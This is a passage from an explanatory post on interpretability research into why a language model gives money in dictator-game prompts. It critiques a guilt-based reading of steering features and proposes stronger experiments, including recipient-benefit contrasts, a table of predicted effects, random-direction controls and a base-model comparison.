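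The comparison with guilt is weaker still. More of the selected features promote negative emotional words than positive ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be closer to avoiding guilt than to seeking satisfaction from doing good. But when they swapped only the emotion-related features between conditions, the gifts hardly changed, so these features can't explain why the model gives. The negative words also include "sorry", "refuse", "decline" and "unfortunate", which assistants often use when they turn down a request.

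The researchers warn that these interpretations describe patterns in the model and are not evidence of humanlike mechanisms. The comparisons are best treated as hypotheses, and the emotion swap counts against the one about guilt.

### A stronger experiment

A better test would describe the decision maker neutrally and vary only whether the recipient gets the gift. In half of the prompts the recipient would receive the money, and in the other half it would go to waste. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of prompts should then depend more on whether anyone benefits than on what kind of person is deciding. The experimenter would also need to vary the sums and the useful size of the gift, so that giving half is not always the generous answer.

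Adding the resulting direction should have different effects depending on what it represents:

| Situation | Other player's welfare | Generous character | Half instead of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gift goes to waste | No effect | Gift may still rise | Gift moves towards half |
| A multiplier changes the value of the gift | Effect depends on the multiplier | Gift rises in most cases | Gift moves towards half every time |
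| The model is an ultimatum responder | Accepts less | Accepts less | Demands closer to half |
| The model divides its own savings | No effect | Little effect | Answer moves towards half |

Researchers could also test Zhang and colleagues' existing direction by asking the model how much it keeps instead of how much it gives. If subtracting the direction makes the model play a selfish character, the model should name an amount near $100. If subtracting it only favours low numbers, the model should name an amount near zero, which would mean giving nearly everything away.

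Removing the direction would show whether the model normally relies on it. If concern for the recipient explains the unsteered gifts, removing the direction should make those gifts smaller, but the model should still do arithmetic and follow the rules as well as before. The experimenter should compare this with random directions that disturb the model's activity by the same amount, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. The experimenter should also test several steering strengths, because the effect can change as the strength increases. In the same study, strengthening a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI eventually removed the disclaimers, and the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher.

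None of this would show where the direction came from, which Zhang and colleagues leave open. Researchers could investigate that by running the same experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If the direction found in the assistant model also changed how much the base model gave, assistant training probably did not create the direction, although it might have made the model rely on it more.
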